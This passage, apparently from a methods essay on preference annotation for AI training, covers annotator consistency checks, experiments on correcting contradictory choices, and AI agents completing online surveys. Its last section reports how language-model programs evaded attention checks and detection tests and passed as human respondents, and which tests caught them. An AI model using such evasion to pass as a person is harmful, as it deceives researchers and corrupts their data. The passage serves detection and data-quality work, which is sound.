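| Transitivity test | 10,000 | Three responses per prompt, shown in separate pairs | Close options or a different criterion for each pair | Asking for the reason behind each choice |
| Scores against choices | 10,000 scores | Both formats for the same person, plus repeats of each | Noise, a coarse scale or a different criterion for each format | Asking which answer the person stands by |
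| Consistency ratio | 15,000 | A "how many times better" answer for all three pairs | Numbers that don't multiply correctly, with or without a cycle | Letting the person correct the number they got wrong |

The most expensive checks are also the hardest to interpret, because an annotator can fail them for more reasons. A project with little money should therefore start with randomised positions and a few repeated items.

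### Can software point out the contradiction?

Software could show annotators their conflicting answers and let them choose which to keep. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested this approach with 110 people, mostly students, who chose between gambles for real money.

1. Participants saw general rules, such as transitivity, and decided for each one whether they wanted it to make some choices for them. About 85% accepted each sensible rule.
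2. They answered 33 questions about gambles, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them.
3. The software showed each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

The researchers used neutral wording that stated only that the rule would have led to a different choice. To measure how many people would comply with anything on the screen, they included a reversed version of each rule. The reverse of transitivity, for example, is "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". About 10% of participants accepted each reversed rule.

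The researchers also ran a shorter version with 500 people on Prolific, using only the independence rule. Under this rule, if you prefer gamble A to gamble B, you should still prefer A when both are mixed with the same third gamble.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to comply | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when a pair repeats | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
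| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The first two rows are encouraging for annotation because they correspond to repeated items and circular triads, and most people who saw such a conflict treated it as a mistake and fixed it. But the online results show no difference between a sensible rule and its opposite. This could be because independence is harder to understand than the first two rules, because of the online setting, or both.

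Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data for each rule separately. People complied significantly more with the sensible version than with the reversed one for only two rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence requires anyone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A from A and B. The reanalysis is inconclusive for the rule on repeated pairs, because there were only seven conflicts with its reversed version.

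Bayle and colleagues then tested the irrelevant-alternatives rule on 451 people on Prolific. Those who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. In the laboratory, the figure for the irrelevant-alternatives rule was 71%. The online experiment changed some of the gambles, but a drop this large suggests that an online prompt leads to far fewer corrections than the same prompt in a supervised room. Half of the online participants had also accepted the reversed rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory, so many may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

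The layout of the screen may matter too. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the reversed rules, which they thought might make the sensible ones look better by comparison. They showed participants all their choices related to a rule, whether or not there was a conflict, and used gambles where someone might have a reason to break the rule, such as avoiding regret. Among the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional, meaning the person kept the choices and eventually rejected the rule, and the other 30% were mistakes that the person corrected.

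All of these experiments used gambles. Annotators comparing two AI responses could contradict themselves for more reasons, and would have to reread both responses to reconsider.

### Consistency on request

If annotators revise contradictory answers, the project's self-agreement will rise whether or not they have thought harder. If they correct 79% of contradictions on repeated pairs, as in the laboratory, self-agreement of 80% would rise to 96%. At the same correction rate, someone who had chosen the original answers by coin flip would go from 50% to about 90%.

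The project therefore has to keep the original answers and calculate self-agreement from those. It should also limit the number of prompts, because people may resolve fewer conflicts as they see more of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of their first conflicts with a rule unresolved and 40% of their last ones, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, which produced more conflicts per person, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

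A project could test whether revised answers are worth collecting. When annotators contradict themselves, the software would point this out to a random half of them and only ask the other half to judge the pair again. Everyone would judge the same pair once more at least a week later. If the prompt helps people work out what they prefer, the prompted group's revised answers should match their later ones more often than the other group's do. Their answers could also match more often because a contradiction is easier to remember than an ordinary question.

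The form could also capture a little of what a facilitator would learn if it offered answers such as "I misread one of them", "they're about equally good" and "I judged them on different things". Without the last two, an annotator who has no settled preference would have to invent one. Asking annotators to review some of their consistent answers too, as Herweg and colleagues did, would make it less obvious which answers they are expected to change.

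### What published datasets contain

Outsiders can't run most of these checks on published preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues say that widely used datasets lack the repeated items, reworded questions or records of time that the checks need, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. They say this in a footnote and don't count datasets, but Abercrombie and colleagues found few papers on intra-annotator agreement, which fits the claim.

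The projects described earlier mostly relied on other kinds of screening, such as the InstructGPT team's hiring test and the attention checks in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. These can exclude someone who doesn't follow instructions, but they don't measure how often the remaining annotators would change their answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that repeated and reworded items cost too much in large projects by arguing that even a small subset would be informative. They don't specify how small it could be. In the imagined project, two repeats per person would raise the cost by 1% and give a useful average. Their recommendation to repeat items across sessions may be harder to follow, since many crowd workers complete a task once and don't come back.

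### When a language model gives the answers

Unlike an interviewer, researchers running an online project usually can't see whether the answers come from a person, and attention checks don't help much. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks were designed to catch people who weren't paying attention or had misunderstood, while language models can reliably follow complicated instructions.

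For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that used a language model to complete surveys on its own. The program evaded detection 99.8% of the time, on checks that included logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", questions that a language model can answer but most people can't, so a correct answer exposes the model. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

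In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a platform that verifies identities and tracks accounts over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. The journal rejected their reply, which discloses that one author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their objection about platforms is still reasonable, because Westwood's experiment shows what a program can do but doesn't measure how many people use one.

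Estimates of actual use vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggested that they came from simple scripts. When the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots beat people on nearly all measures of data quality, so a project that selects for quality would tend to keep their responses.

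Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people they met in person and on several AI agents. Five tests separated the two groups well, and attention checks weren't among them. The researchers then used those five tests on seven platforms, including these:

| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
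|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Some of the failures may have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. The tests could also miss people who only use a language model for help. The tests never caught an agent whose designer knew all of them in advance, but running that agent cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1. That cost is less of a deterrent for annotation work that pays better, and it may fall.

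The most effective test looked for unnatural typing, such as a very regular rhythm or too few keystrokes. Most preference tasks involve only clicking, so to use this test a project would have to ask annotators to write reasons for some of their choices. Even then, an annotator may choose a response themselves and have a language model write the reason. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question.

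Repeated items can't reliably identify annotators who use language models, because the models are often more consistent than people. In the 2026 tests of language-model judges, the best ones changed their verdict on fewer than 4% of MT-Bench pairs after an order swap. Suppose 50 of the 500 annotators secretly use a model that gives the same answer on 97% of repeats, while the others give the same answer on 80%. The project's average rises from 80% to 81.7%, so the data look slightly better. About 37 of the 50 get a perfect score on their ten repeats, but so do about 48 of the people who did the work themselves, which means a perfect score doesn't prove cheating.

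A project team could have a small group do the same task in person, as Zhang and colleagues did to calibrate their tests. If the online annotators are much more consistent than the in-person group, the team should find out why before trusting the online labels.
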